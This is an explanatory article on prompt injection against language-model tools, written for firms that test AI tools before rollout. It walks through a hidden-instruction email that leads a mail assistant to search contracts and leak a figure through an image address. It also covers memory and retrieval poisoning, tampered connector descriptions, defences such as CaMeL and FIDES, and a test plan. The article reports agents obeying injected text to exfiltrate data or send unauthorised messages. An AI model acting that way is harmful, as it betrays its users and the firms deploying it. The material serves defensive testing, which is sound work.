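# Testing AI Tools for Prompt Injection Before Rollout, and Managing the Risk That Vendor Patches Leave

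## What prompt injection is and who can fix what

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that generates text. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them although neither the developer nor the user intended it to. The harm depends on what the software can do. A chatbot with no access to other systems or data may give a silly answer, while an assistant connected to a company's mail and files may send those files to a stranger. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software risks, again ranked prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language-model applications, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

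### One stream of text

For every answer, an AI assistant's software assembles a much longer text than the user sees in the chat box. The text starts with the system prompt, in which the developer describes the assistant's job and rules. The user's request comes next, followed by whatever the software has fetched to help with it, such as search results, emails or pages from a manual. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), calculates a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats.

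*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the separators developers put between parts of the context do not isolate them. The model processes the whole context together, so text from an untrusted source can imitate text from a trusted one. Each earlier token has an attention weight, which sets how strongly it influences the next token. A successful injection shifts weight from the developer's instructions to its own.

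Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older problem in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run as a command. Language models have no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that developers may never fix prompt injection as completely as they fixed SQL injection.

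### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Riley Goodside demonstrated the weakness in OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2022 with a translation task. The prompt asked the model to translate the text below it into French, but that text told the model to ignore the request and output a joke phrase, which it did. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. In May of that year, a Twitter user had already coined the phrase "prompt injection" and the company Preamble had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI, but Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, popularized the name, which he based on SQL injection. Within days, a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, was publicly attacked by strangers, who got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

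Willison first suggested the remedy used for databases, which is to give the model its instructions and its data as separate inputs. One GPT-3 model already had separate fields for the two, and injection through the data field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that this remedy was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models are built.

In all these cases the attacker typed the instruction into the tool, which is direct injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect injection, in which the attacker never touches the tool but leaves the instruction where the tool will later read it, such as on a web page that a search brings up, in an email, or in a code library that a programming assistant consults. The paper demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. When a user opened the chat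 in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser, invisible text on the current page could steer the answers.

For an organisation, the practical difference between direct and indirect injection is who gets hurt. In direct injection, the user attacks the company, as when a customer gets a support chatbot to run a database query. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that the victim is often the user. The victim can also be the employer. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden instructions for a recruiter's screening tool to approve the candidate.

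Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce material that its maker has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. An older OWASP text, *LLM01*, instead uses "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, whereas NIST treats a jailbreak as an attack with one particular aim, which an attacker can also pursue through indirect injection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) separates jailbreaking from prompt injection, because developers who confuse them tend to conclude that both are only an embarrassment for the model provider and don't concern them. This separation is more useful for a buyer. A hidden instruction to forward an invoice involves no forbidden material, so a buyer can learn little from a good score on jailbreak tests about whether an email can redirect the assistant.

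### A mail assistant, step by step

Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant that can read the user's mailbox, search the firm's shared files and show images in its answers. Software like this, in which a language model takes actions through tools, is called an agent. Its links to the mailbox and files are called connectors.

An attacker who knows only an employee's email address sends that employee a message that looks like a supplier's newsletter. Below the visible text, the message contains instructions for AI assistants, written in white on a white background. The instructions are to search recent contracts and include in the answer an image whose web address contains a figure from one of them.

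The next morning, the employee asks for a summary of the overnight mail. The model first outputs a tool call, a structured line that names a tool (here the mailbox reader) and its settings. The software runs the tool and adds the messages, including the newsletter, to the context. The context now contains the attacker's paragraph along with the developer's rules and the employee's request.

The model next outputs another tool call instead of the summary, this time to search the shared files. The search runs with the employee's permissions, so the file server allows it, and the results enter the context too. Then the model writes a good summary and adds the image address, with the contract figure appended to the address. To display the image, the employee's device requests that address from the attacker's server, which logs the request, including the figure. The attack works without a click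 or a stolen password, and the employee sees only a summary and perhaps a broken image.

NIST describes a simpler variant, in which the model forwards selected emails to the attacker's inbox. In another, from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to deal with the overnight mail, and the agent shares bank statements with a stranger. OpenAI advises users to give narrower instructions, which makes the attack harder but doesn't guarantee that it will fail.

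The injection in the newsletter might also fail. Language models do not always respond to the same message in the same way, so a message that does no harm one day can work the next, and a tester learns very little from sending it once.

Willison calls the combination that makes such a theft possible the "lethal trifecta": exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and a way to communicate with the outside. In the example these are the newsletter, the shared files and the image address. Without a way to communicate with the outside, the figure would go no further than the employee's own screen. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown such thefts, and says that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by locking down the route out. This stops the theft by that route, but the model remains as open to hostile text as before, and any other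 route out, such as a link the user might click or a request to another service, makes the theft possible again.

Prompt injection can cause harms other than data theft, and some of them require fewer conditions. An agent that can delete records or pay invoices can do damage without sending data anywhere. The "Agents Rule of Two", a variant that Willison reproduces, covers this by grouping sensitive systems with private data, and changes to a system with outside communication. Under this rule, an agent that needs all three conditions in one session should not run without human supervision. An attack that only slants an assistant's answer requires even fewer conditions. In another of OpenAI's examples, hidden text in a property listing gets an assistant to recommend that property over better flats, and the attacker needs only a user who takes the advice.

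### Related attacks that a test should cover

Some assistants keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or the state of a project. Greshake and colleagues foresaw that an injection could copy itself into this long-term memory. Each new conversation then loads the injected note, even if the hostile email has been deleted. A test that starts every attempt from a clean session will miss this.

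Poisoned retrieval documents work in a similar way, through a shared document collection. Many business tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection and pastes the best matches into the context before the model answers. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can reach every user whose question retrieves it. NIST cites research in which a single crafted document served several different hostile aims. A document can also do harm through false information alone, such as a wrong bank account number for a supplier, and a filter that looks for commands will let it through.

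Each connector also adds to the context a description, in ordinary language, of what its tools do, and the model uses these descriptions to choose between tools. A dishonest supplier can hide instructions in the description, or can supply a clean one for the security review and change it afterwards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connectors, makes it easy to combine tools from many suppliers. Even a connector from an honest supplier can be dangerous. The official connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, could read messages that anyone can post, open private code and publish changes. Willison notes that this put the whole trifecta in a single tool.

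An attacker can also insert hostile text into the user's own request. Some assistants accept web links that open the chat with a question already filled in, and a few send the question automatically. An attacker can write the question and persuade someone to click the link. Greshake and colleagues described a cruder version in which a web page adds extra text to whatever the visitor copies from it, and the visitor then pastes that into a chatbot. In both versions the hostile text is entered as the user's own input, so a defence that treats only documents as untrusted gives no protection.

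Excessive permissions are a weakness rather than an attack, but they determine how much an attacker can achieve with the other attacks. OWASP calls this weakness excessive agency, and *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) divides it into too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. It rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. A mail assistant that only summarises messages doesn't need a tool that deletes them, so a tester who finds one should ask why it is there.

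### What each party can change

A typical business AI tool involves at least three parties. The model provider trains the model, the application vendor builds and sells a product around it, and the deploying organisation uses that product. One company can hold more than one of these roles. For example, OpenAI trains its models and also sells ChatGPT, and a bank that builds its own agent on another company's model is its own application vendor.

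The provider can train the model to give less weight to instructions in untrusted text, and it can run monitors that block attacks it has seen. OpenAI does both, and values the monitors partly because it can update them quickly. In December 2025, it also described a cycle of finding new attacks internally and shipping mitigations for its browser agent before outsiders used the attacks. Better training helps every product built on the model by making attacks less likely to succeed, but it sets no firm limit on what happens when one does.

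Firm limits have to come from ordinary program code, which is mostly the application vendor's responsibility. Red Hat, a software company, recommends that each tool itself check whether an action is authorised and never rely on the model for this. In the mail example, the vendor could stop the assistant from loading images from unknown addresses, and could also disable file search as soon as an outside message enters the session. David C endorses the second measure as a general rule that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party.

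The deploying organisation cannot change the model or the vendor's code, but it chooses the connectors, the accounts they use, the files those accounts can reach, the actions that need a person's approval and the records it keeps. Under Microsoft's own account of shared responsibility, the customer is responsible for user training, access control and data governance even when it buys a finished service such as the Copilot assistant. The customer's responsibility grows as it builds more for itself. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) makes an organisation that allows plug-ins responsible for vetting them, and one that builds its own agents also responsible for the design and the data flows. Nobody else will have tested a customer's particular combination of tools, such as one vendor's mail connector with another's web browser, and Willison says bluntly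 that vendors cannot protect customers who combine tools in this way.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from a framework that divides 247 control objectives among five roles. But in practice, according to the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, the provider blames the configuration, the cloud company blames the customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model. A tester can prevent some of these disputes by recording, for every successful attack, which component let it through and who controls that component. In the mail example, the tester would make three entries, for the model that followed the newsletter's instructions, the screen that loaded the image, and the account that could open every contract in the firm.

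### How flaws are reported and repaired

Researchers who find a flaw in a product usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the vendor privately, give it time to fix the flaw (90 days is a common limit), and then publish. A customer who finds a flaw through its own testing can do the same.

Many such flaws receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label that vendors, customers and scanning software can all use to refer to the same flaw. The system works well for a defect in a particular product, such as a chat window that loads any image, but poorly for a model's general tendency to follow text in documents, because no later version removes that tendency.

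The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, with 9.0 and above counted as critical. The base score depends on whether an attacker can strike over a network, whether the attack needs an account or some action by the victim, and how badly it harms secrecy, accuracy and availability. It doesn't account for what each customer has connected to the tool, so the same flaw may expose harmless documents at one firm and merger plans at another. Each organisation therefore has to adjust the score for its own setup, using the environmental metrics that CVSS provides.

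Vendors deliver repairs in two main ways. With a server-side fix, the vendor changes its own systems and every customer gets the new version at once, as happened with a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. This is quick, but the customer often can't confirm the fix without repeating the attack. The vendor can also replace the model without customers noticing, so a test from before rollout describes the product only as it was on the day of the test. Fixes that the customer must install are common for coding assistants, plug-ins and connectors that run on the organisation's own machines. The organisation remains exposed until it has updated every copy, so it needs to know where its copies are. Some repairs need action from both sides, because the vendor adds a protective setting that an administrator has to switch on.

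Neither kind of fix necessarily removes what an earlier attack left behind. A hostile note in an assistant's memory, or a planted document in a shared collection, can stay there until someone finds and deletes it.

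## Arguments about whether the weakness can be removed

A programmer who finds an SQL injection flaw can remove it completely, and a small example shows why. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '[visitor's text]'
```

The database works out the structure of the command only after the pasting. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the database takes it as the end of the name and treats the rest of the text as part of the command. The visitor can then add a condition that is true of every row and see everybody's orders. In a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command with a gap in it:

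```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database fixes the structure of the command at this point. The visitor's text arrives separately to fill the gap, and whatever it contains, the database only looks for a customer whose name matches it.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. In the National Cyber Security Centre's post, David C writes that inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'". The post describes detectors, training models to favour the real instructions, and marking data more clearly as attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it.

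David C prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so an organisation can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If it can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. SQL injection declined slowly even though it has a complete remedy. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010.

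This argument rests on how current models work, so a differently built model might escape it.

### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still be vulnerable. Suppose an email asks an assistant to process a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The email hides no command, but whether the assistant should act depends on whether the head really did approve the refund, which the assistant can't verify from the email alone.

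They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on the sender, the receiver, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the conditions under which it is shared. An attacker supplies a false value for one of these, such as an approval that nobody gave. The formal argument then runs as follows:

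1. When the agent decides whether to act, it has only an observation, which consists of facts it has verified and claims it hasn't.
2. Two situations produce exactly the same observation. In one, the head approved the refund and the agent should act. In the other, an attacker wrote the same email and the agent should not.
3. The agent's decision depends only on the observation, so it acts with the same probability, *p*, in both situations.
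4. In the attack, the agent errs by acting, with probability *p*. In the honest case, it errs by refusing, with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

An agent that accepts such requests one time in ten therefore accepts a tenth of the attacks and rejects nine tenths of the legitimate requests.

The algebra is simple and correct, so the conclusion depends on the second premise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they do not prove that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. Whether one does depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls. If the assistant can look up the approval in the finance system, the two situations no longer look alike and the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because each means of verification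 covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent. This forecast is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The proof also doesn't depend on any property of language models, so it applies equally to a clerk who receives the same email. Firms deal with that case by having the clerk ring the department head. The theorem rules out only an agent that acts on unverifiable claims without checking them and still makes neither kind of mistake.

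Their experiments fit this reading. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version of each pair, that clause claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Two of Meta's injection detectors, which saw only the email, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector could hardly do better, since the answer depended on what the user had authorised. In another test, an attacking model revised its emails after each failure and got an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by forging an earlier message from the user. But the assistant was instructed to send messages without asking the user, which removed the easiest check available.

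A clear rule from the user also helped. When one email thread mixed an authorised request with an unauthorised one, GPT-5.4 sent the unauthorised message in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. Once the user had said that messages to outsiders needed sign-off, the rates fell to 0% and 12%. The test involved no deliberate attack, so the result is better evidence about careless delegation than about a determined attacker.

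### Limits outside the model

Both arguments concern the model's decisions. A developer can still build the surrounding software so that a bad decision does little harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and ask what narrower agents could do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted content, the software must make it impossible for that content to trigger any harmful action.

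They describe six patterns, which give the model varying amounts of freedom. In the strictest, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order, and never sees the results. Another pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a very limited answer. If an agent is collecting invoices, a hostile file could be wrongly counted as one, but instructions in the file can't make the agent send other files. A third pattern protects against users, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The software turns the customer's request into a database search and deletes the original words before the model writes its reply.

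The remaining three patterns fix the agent's actions in advance, or at least keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. The assistant first commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or another step, but it can change the whole body of the email.

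The bluntest limit is to take tools away. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a hypothetical twin that has the same plan and controls but whose model never follows untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an injection reveals nothing that the attacker could not also have learned from the twin. The paper proves that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted content, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. This holds whatever the attacker writes, which testing against a list of known attacks could not show.

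The theorem holds only if the plan exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, each injection can trigger at most one tool call, and the moment at which the model obeys does not depend on the secrets. It also assumes that the attacker may see the agent's messages but not their exact timing. It covers only leaks, not other harms such as an injection that deletes records. The protection also makes a mail assistant less useful, because the assistant can no longer send a reply after reading a message. An agent that refused every tool call would be perfectly secure by this standard, so a tester has to measure utility separately.

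A developer can keep the sending tool and require a person's approval, but the protection depends on what the approval covers. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply and the software treats this as permission to send the next message, whatever it contains. An injection uses that permission to send private data, and the software then blocks the real reply because the permission has been used up. If the approval covers the exact text and recipient, the software blocks the injected message unless it is identical to the approved one.

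### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), gives an agent more freedom than this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it using the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes.

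A planning model sees only this request. It has not read the notes, and it writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = reader("find Bob's email address", notes)
title   = reader("find the document Bob asked for", notes)
file    = fetch(title)
send_email(to = address, attachment = file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. The "reader" is a second model with no tools that can only return a value. Its answers go into variables that the planning model never receives, so text in the notes cannot add a line to the program.

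Willison had proposed this division between two models in 2023, and the DeepMind paper identified a flaw in it. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address. The program then runs as planned and sends the document to the attacker. CaMeL therefore attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag, one recording where a value came from and the other who may read it. A value inherits the tags of the data it is derived from, so the address carries the notes' tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call and the tags to a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call. A policy might allow the email to go to a known address and have the software ask the user about any other.

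*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a new branch. This holds even if the model that reads the untrusted data does everything the attacker wants.

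An attack can still succeed while the agent follows its plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step to close cookie notices, so they put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site without leaving its plan. Tags help little here, because a policy can check the address an email is going to but not whether a click at some point on the screen is safe.

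The tags also depend on policies that somebody has to write and maintain, and Willison worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will start approving everything. The tracking code can have gaps too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies two in CaMeL, one in a retry loop that runs outside the tracked part of the program.

Combining agents creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without any policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction. The first two agents correctly treated it as data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The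 researchers closed the gap by adding a separate, software-enforced channel for data passed between agents. A firm that buys protected agents from several vendors can't assume the protection will hold when the agents work together.

The loss of utility is large but seems to be shrinking. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The test left out real policies, which could block more tasks. The loss is greater for computer use. Foerster and colleagues found that, of the 109 tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected agent completed 28% with one attempt and 57% with five.

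### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older technique in which software labels data and restricts where the labelled data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design built around this technique. The planning model in FIDES chooses one step at a time, so it can react to some of what it finds.

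Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything that combines trusted and untrusted data is labeled untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Before a tool call, ordinary code checks two rules. An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it, and a message may be sent only if every recipient may read everything in it.

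Applied strictly, the first rule would stop a mail assistant as soon as it opened an outside message, since everything the model wrote afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES gets around this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add it to the calendar:

1. The software fetches the emails and stores their text in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name.
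2. A separate model without tools reads the text and answers whether it contains a meeting request. The software forces the answer to be yes or no.
3. The planning model sees this one word and decides what to do next.
4. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the date and the names into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool unseen.

An attacker can still cause a false "yes" and put a bogus meeting in the calendar, but a single yes or no is too short to carry an instruction to forward the contracts. The firm has to decide whether its policy should accept a yes or no from an untrusted source, and it may well decide differently for a calendar entry than for a payment.

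Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality guarantee called explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't flow directly into a place where the attacker can read it. The guarantee doesn't cover what an attacker infers from the agent's choices. If an agent posts a public notice only when a contract exceeds a certain sum, the notice reveals that the contract exceeds that sum. A stricter guarantee would cover such inferences, but it would require barring the agent from almost any outside action after it had read something confidential.

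The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its rules switched off and none with them on, so the hiding stopped most of the attacks and the rules stopped the rest. The set-up favoured FIDES, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which guaranteed that the labels were correct. A firm has to label its own mail, files and databases without knowing where attacks will come from, and the rules can't catch an attack in a field wrongly marked as trusted.

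The protection made the agent much less useful. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 75% of the office tasks, while FIDES completed 59%. On banking tasks, the figures were 99% and 53%. Better models narrow the gap. On travel tasks, FIDES rose from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with OpenAI's o1, and both models are now old. But some of the loss is deliberate. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks them because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

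Defenders face the same problem that the impossibility argument describes. The designs get their guarantees by preventing untrusted content from choosing an action, even when the content is legitimate. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look better than they are because the usual benchmarks contain few tasks in which an agent has to act on what it reads. They tested eight defences on such tasks, and none combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay.

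### What a patch can close

A programmer can search a website's code for every command that includes pasted text, replace each one with a parameterised query and be finished. A vendor that patches an AI tool has no such list. If the vendor of the mail assistant from the previous section stripped white-on-white text from incoming mail, the newsletter attack would fail, but the same paragraph might still work in visible text or in an attached file. Blocking images from unknown addresses would block one way to send data out, but the model would be as easy to mislead as before.

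A patch is more useful if it changes what ordinary code permits. The earlier rule that disables file search once an outside message arrives covers attacks that nobody has written yet, but only for that tool and only if the software correctly recognises outside messages. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it. A customer can ask a vendor how a patch reduces it, then repeat the original attack after changing how the malicious instructions get in and how the data gets out.

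The timing of a new restriction also needs checking. Dongol compares agents that lock their sending tool at different moments. If the lock comes after the agent has read both the hostile email and a secret, an injected message can go out before the lock takes effect. If it comes after the email but before the secret, the agent can still give away anything in its memory from earlier sessions. Only locking the tool before the agent opens the email prevents both.

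## Controlled tests before rollout

A firm that buys an AI tool can rarely inspect the labels, policies and locks that the vendor says protect the tool, but it can test the tool by putting hostile text where the tool will read it and recording what the tool does. The firm can do this safely before any employee uses the tool if it uses made-up data, harmless attack goals and accounts it controls.

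OWASP offers a free catalogue of such tests, the AI Testing Guide. Version 1.0 dates from November 2025 and covers the application, model, data and infrastructure layers, according to Srivastava in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The application tests include one for prompt injection, one for indirect prompt injection and one for leaks of sensitive data. The guide is still an "incubator" project. OWASP's *AI security testing* treats injection tests as an addition to conventional security testing, so the firm still needs an ordinary check of its servers, code and passwords.

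### Listing the ways in and out

The tester first lists everything the tool reads that an outsider could have written. For the mail assistant from the first section, this includes message bodies, subject lines, attachments, calendar invitations and any shared file that a supplier can edit. Tool descriptions and error messages also belong on the list, although users rarely see them.

The same hostile text can fail in one of these places and succeed in another. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tried identical text in a tool's output and in its description. Gemini-3-Flash followed it 8.8% of the time in the output and 74.6% in the description, while GPT-4.1 followed it 54.9% of the time in the output and 6.8% in the description. They tested 13 models, and in 35 of the 78 pairs, the model that looked safer in one place looked less safe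 in the other. Most models had no such large gap, and testing only tool outputs understated the worse of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points, but a buyer can't know in advance whether its tool runs on one of the exceptions.

Coding agents show a similar effect. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini by placing the same hostile text in different places. The attack succeeded in 8.9% of attempts when the text was in a debugging file, 35.6% when it was in a log, and 93.3% when it was in an error message that came back after the agent's own action. A tester who planted text only in documents would have judged this agent fairly safe.

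Next, the tester records which account each connector uses, what that account can open and what it can change. The tester can start with the vendor's documentation but relies on the tool's actual permissions in the firm's own settings.

Exfiltration channels are harder to list because some of them aren't tools. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a command-line assistant that was reading a spreadsheet. An instruction in one cell got the model to write a string of control characters that contained data from other rows. When the Mac's terminal program displayed the answer, it interpreted the characters and looked up an internet address containing the data, so the data got out without the model calling a tool to send it. The list therefore has to cover every program that displays or processes the tool's output, as well as the actions on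 the vendor's feature page.

### From lists to attack cases

The tester pairs each way in with the harms that the connectors and channels make possible. If the mail assistant could also send messages, edit files and keep notes between sessions, part of the resulting table might look like this:

| Where the hostile text is | Attacker's goal | Connector involved | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
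| Body of an outside email | Leak a contract figure | File search | The figure appears in the log of the tester's image server |
| PDF attachment | Forward an internal message | Mail sending | The message arrives in the tester's outside mailbox |
| Calendar invitation | Delete a file | Shared files | The file has gone |
| File that a supplier can edit | Change a supplier's bank details in an answer | File search | The answer contains the planted account number |
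| Description of a new connector | Copy the user's searches | The new connector | Its log contains the searches |
| Body of an outside email | Store a lasting instruction | Memory | The note turns up in a new session |

Combining five entry points with six attacker goals gives 30 test cases, minus any that make no sense. Researchers build the large public benchmarks the same way, so a benchmark can have many cases but little variety. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public contest, contains 208,095 different attack texts, all from four scenarios.

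Chang and colleagues suggest a better measure of variety, which sorts attacks by nine yes-or-no properties: whether the system trusts the source, and whether the instruction is split across several documents, is visible to the user, needs decoding, waits for a condition, alters the agent's memory, concerns the same topic as the user's request, changes which tools the agent uses rather than only the content, and lets the user's task finish. Most attacks in the nine benchmarks they examined were visible, in one piece, in plain words, unconditional and without any effect on memory. Of the 144 possible pairs of property values, 19 never occurred in any benchmark, including 15 of the 36 pairs that combine two less common values.

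These gaps matter because attacks with the missing properties have worked on real products. One attack on the coding agent Devin used two web pages. The first made the agent start a local server that exposed its files, and the second made it open that server to the internet. A filter that checks each page separately could easily pass both. Testing all 512 combinations of the nine properties would be too much for most firms, but a tester can check that every relevant pair of properties occurs in at least one test case. However, the count covers only kinds of attack and doesn't indicate which kinds a particular firm is likely to face.

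### Setting up the copy

The test copy should have the same model version, system prompt, connectors and permissions as the tool staff will use, but with fictional mailboxes, files and colleagues. If the vendor has no test environment, a separate set of accounts is usually enough.

The tester plants a different marker in each file, using values that occur nowhere else, such as a contract worth exactly £418,263.57, so that the tester can tell which file leaked. The firm also owns the attacker's mailbox and web server, so the tester can check their logs to see what arrived. Searching the logs for the exact value can miss a leak, because the model may have rounded the figure, split it or encoded it, as in the terminal attack.

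Before planting an attack, the tester asks the tool openly, as a user, to do what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this check in the AgentDojo benchmark. If the tool can't forward a message even when its own user asks, its failure to forward one for an attacker doesn't show that it resists attacks. Incomplete attack goals cause the same problem. In *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), about 30% of the goals written by GPT-4 lacked a detail that the tool needed, such as the currency for a sale of Bitcoin. An agent would have stopped to ask for it, and the attack would have counted as a failure.

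After each attempt, the tester restores the copy to its original state, since a leftover email or note could affect the next result. For memory attacks, the tester needs to run a second session before the reset. In an attack described by Chang and colleagues, a document about Einstein made Microsoft's Copilot ask, after its summary, whether it had been helpful. Whether the user answered yes or no, Copilot stored a hostile instruction that affected later conversations. A tester who stopped after the summary would have seen only a normal, helpful answer.

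### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Testers should judge the result by what the tool did, because its answer can mislead in both directions. A careful assistant may warn the user that a message asked for a contract figure, and quote the request. A search of the answer for the attack's wording would count this refusal as a successful attack. The assistant in the first section wrote a good summary while it leaked the figure, so a check of the summary alone would have missed the leak.

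When an attack tries to make the agent take an action, ordinary code can check whether it succeeded by comparing the mailbox, files and logs before and after the run. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method instead of a second language model as judge, because an attack that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

Some harms consist only of words, such as a false figure in a summary, and these usually do need a judge. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge and had three experts check 300 of its decisions. It agreed with the experts' majority in 91% to 93% of cases. That is good enough to compare two tools with very different scores, but a firm with a 1% limit can't rely on a judge that disagrees with experts 7% to 9% of the time. People should read every apparent success and a sample of the apparent failures.

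The tester also needs to run each task without the attack. In *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 reviewed code changes and approved 27% of them when no attack was present. With a simple planted instruction to approve, the rate was 30%, so the attack had almost no effect. With a message that claimed to be from a senior engineer, the rate was 86%.

For attacks with several steps, it helps to record how far each one got. InjecAgent scores data theft in two stages, finding the data and sending it. An agent built on GPT-4 found the data in 32.7% of cases and, when it did, sent it 97.7% of the time. The model so rarely stopped a theft at the second stage that protection there would have had to come from the surrounding software.

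### Measuring usefulness as well as security

The tester measures three rates:

```
Utility              = legitimate tasks completed, no attack present
                       ---------------------------------------------
                       all task runs with no attack present

Utility under attack = legitimate tasks completed, attack present
                       ------------------------------------------
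                       all runs with an attack present

Attack success rate  = runs in which the attacker's goal is reached
                       --------------------------------------------
                       all runs with an attack present
```

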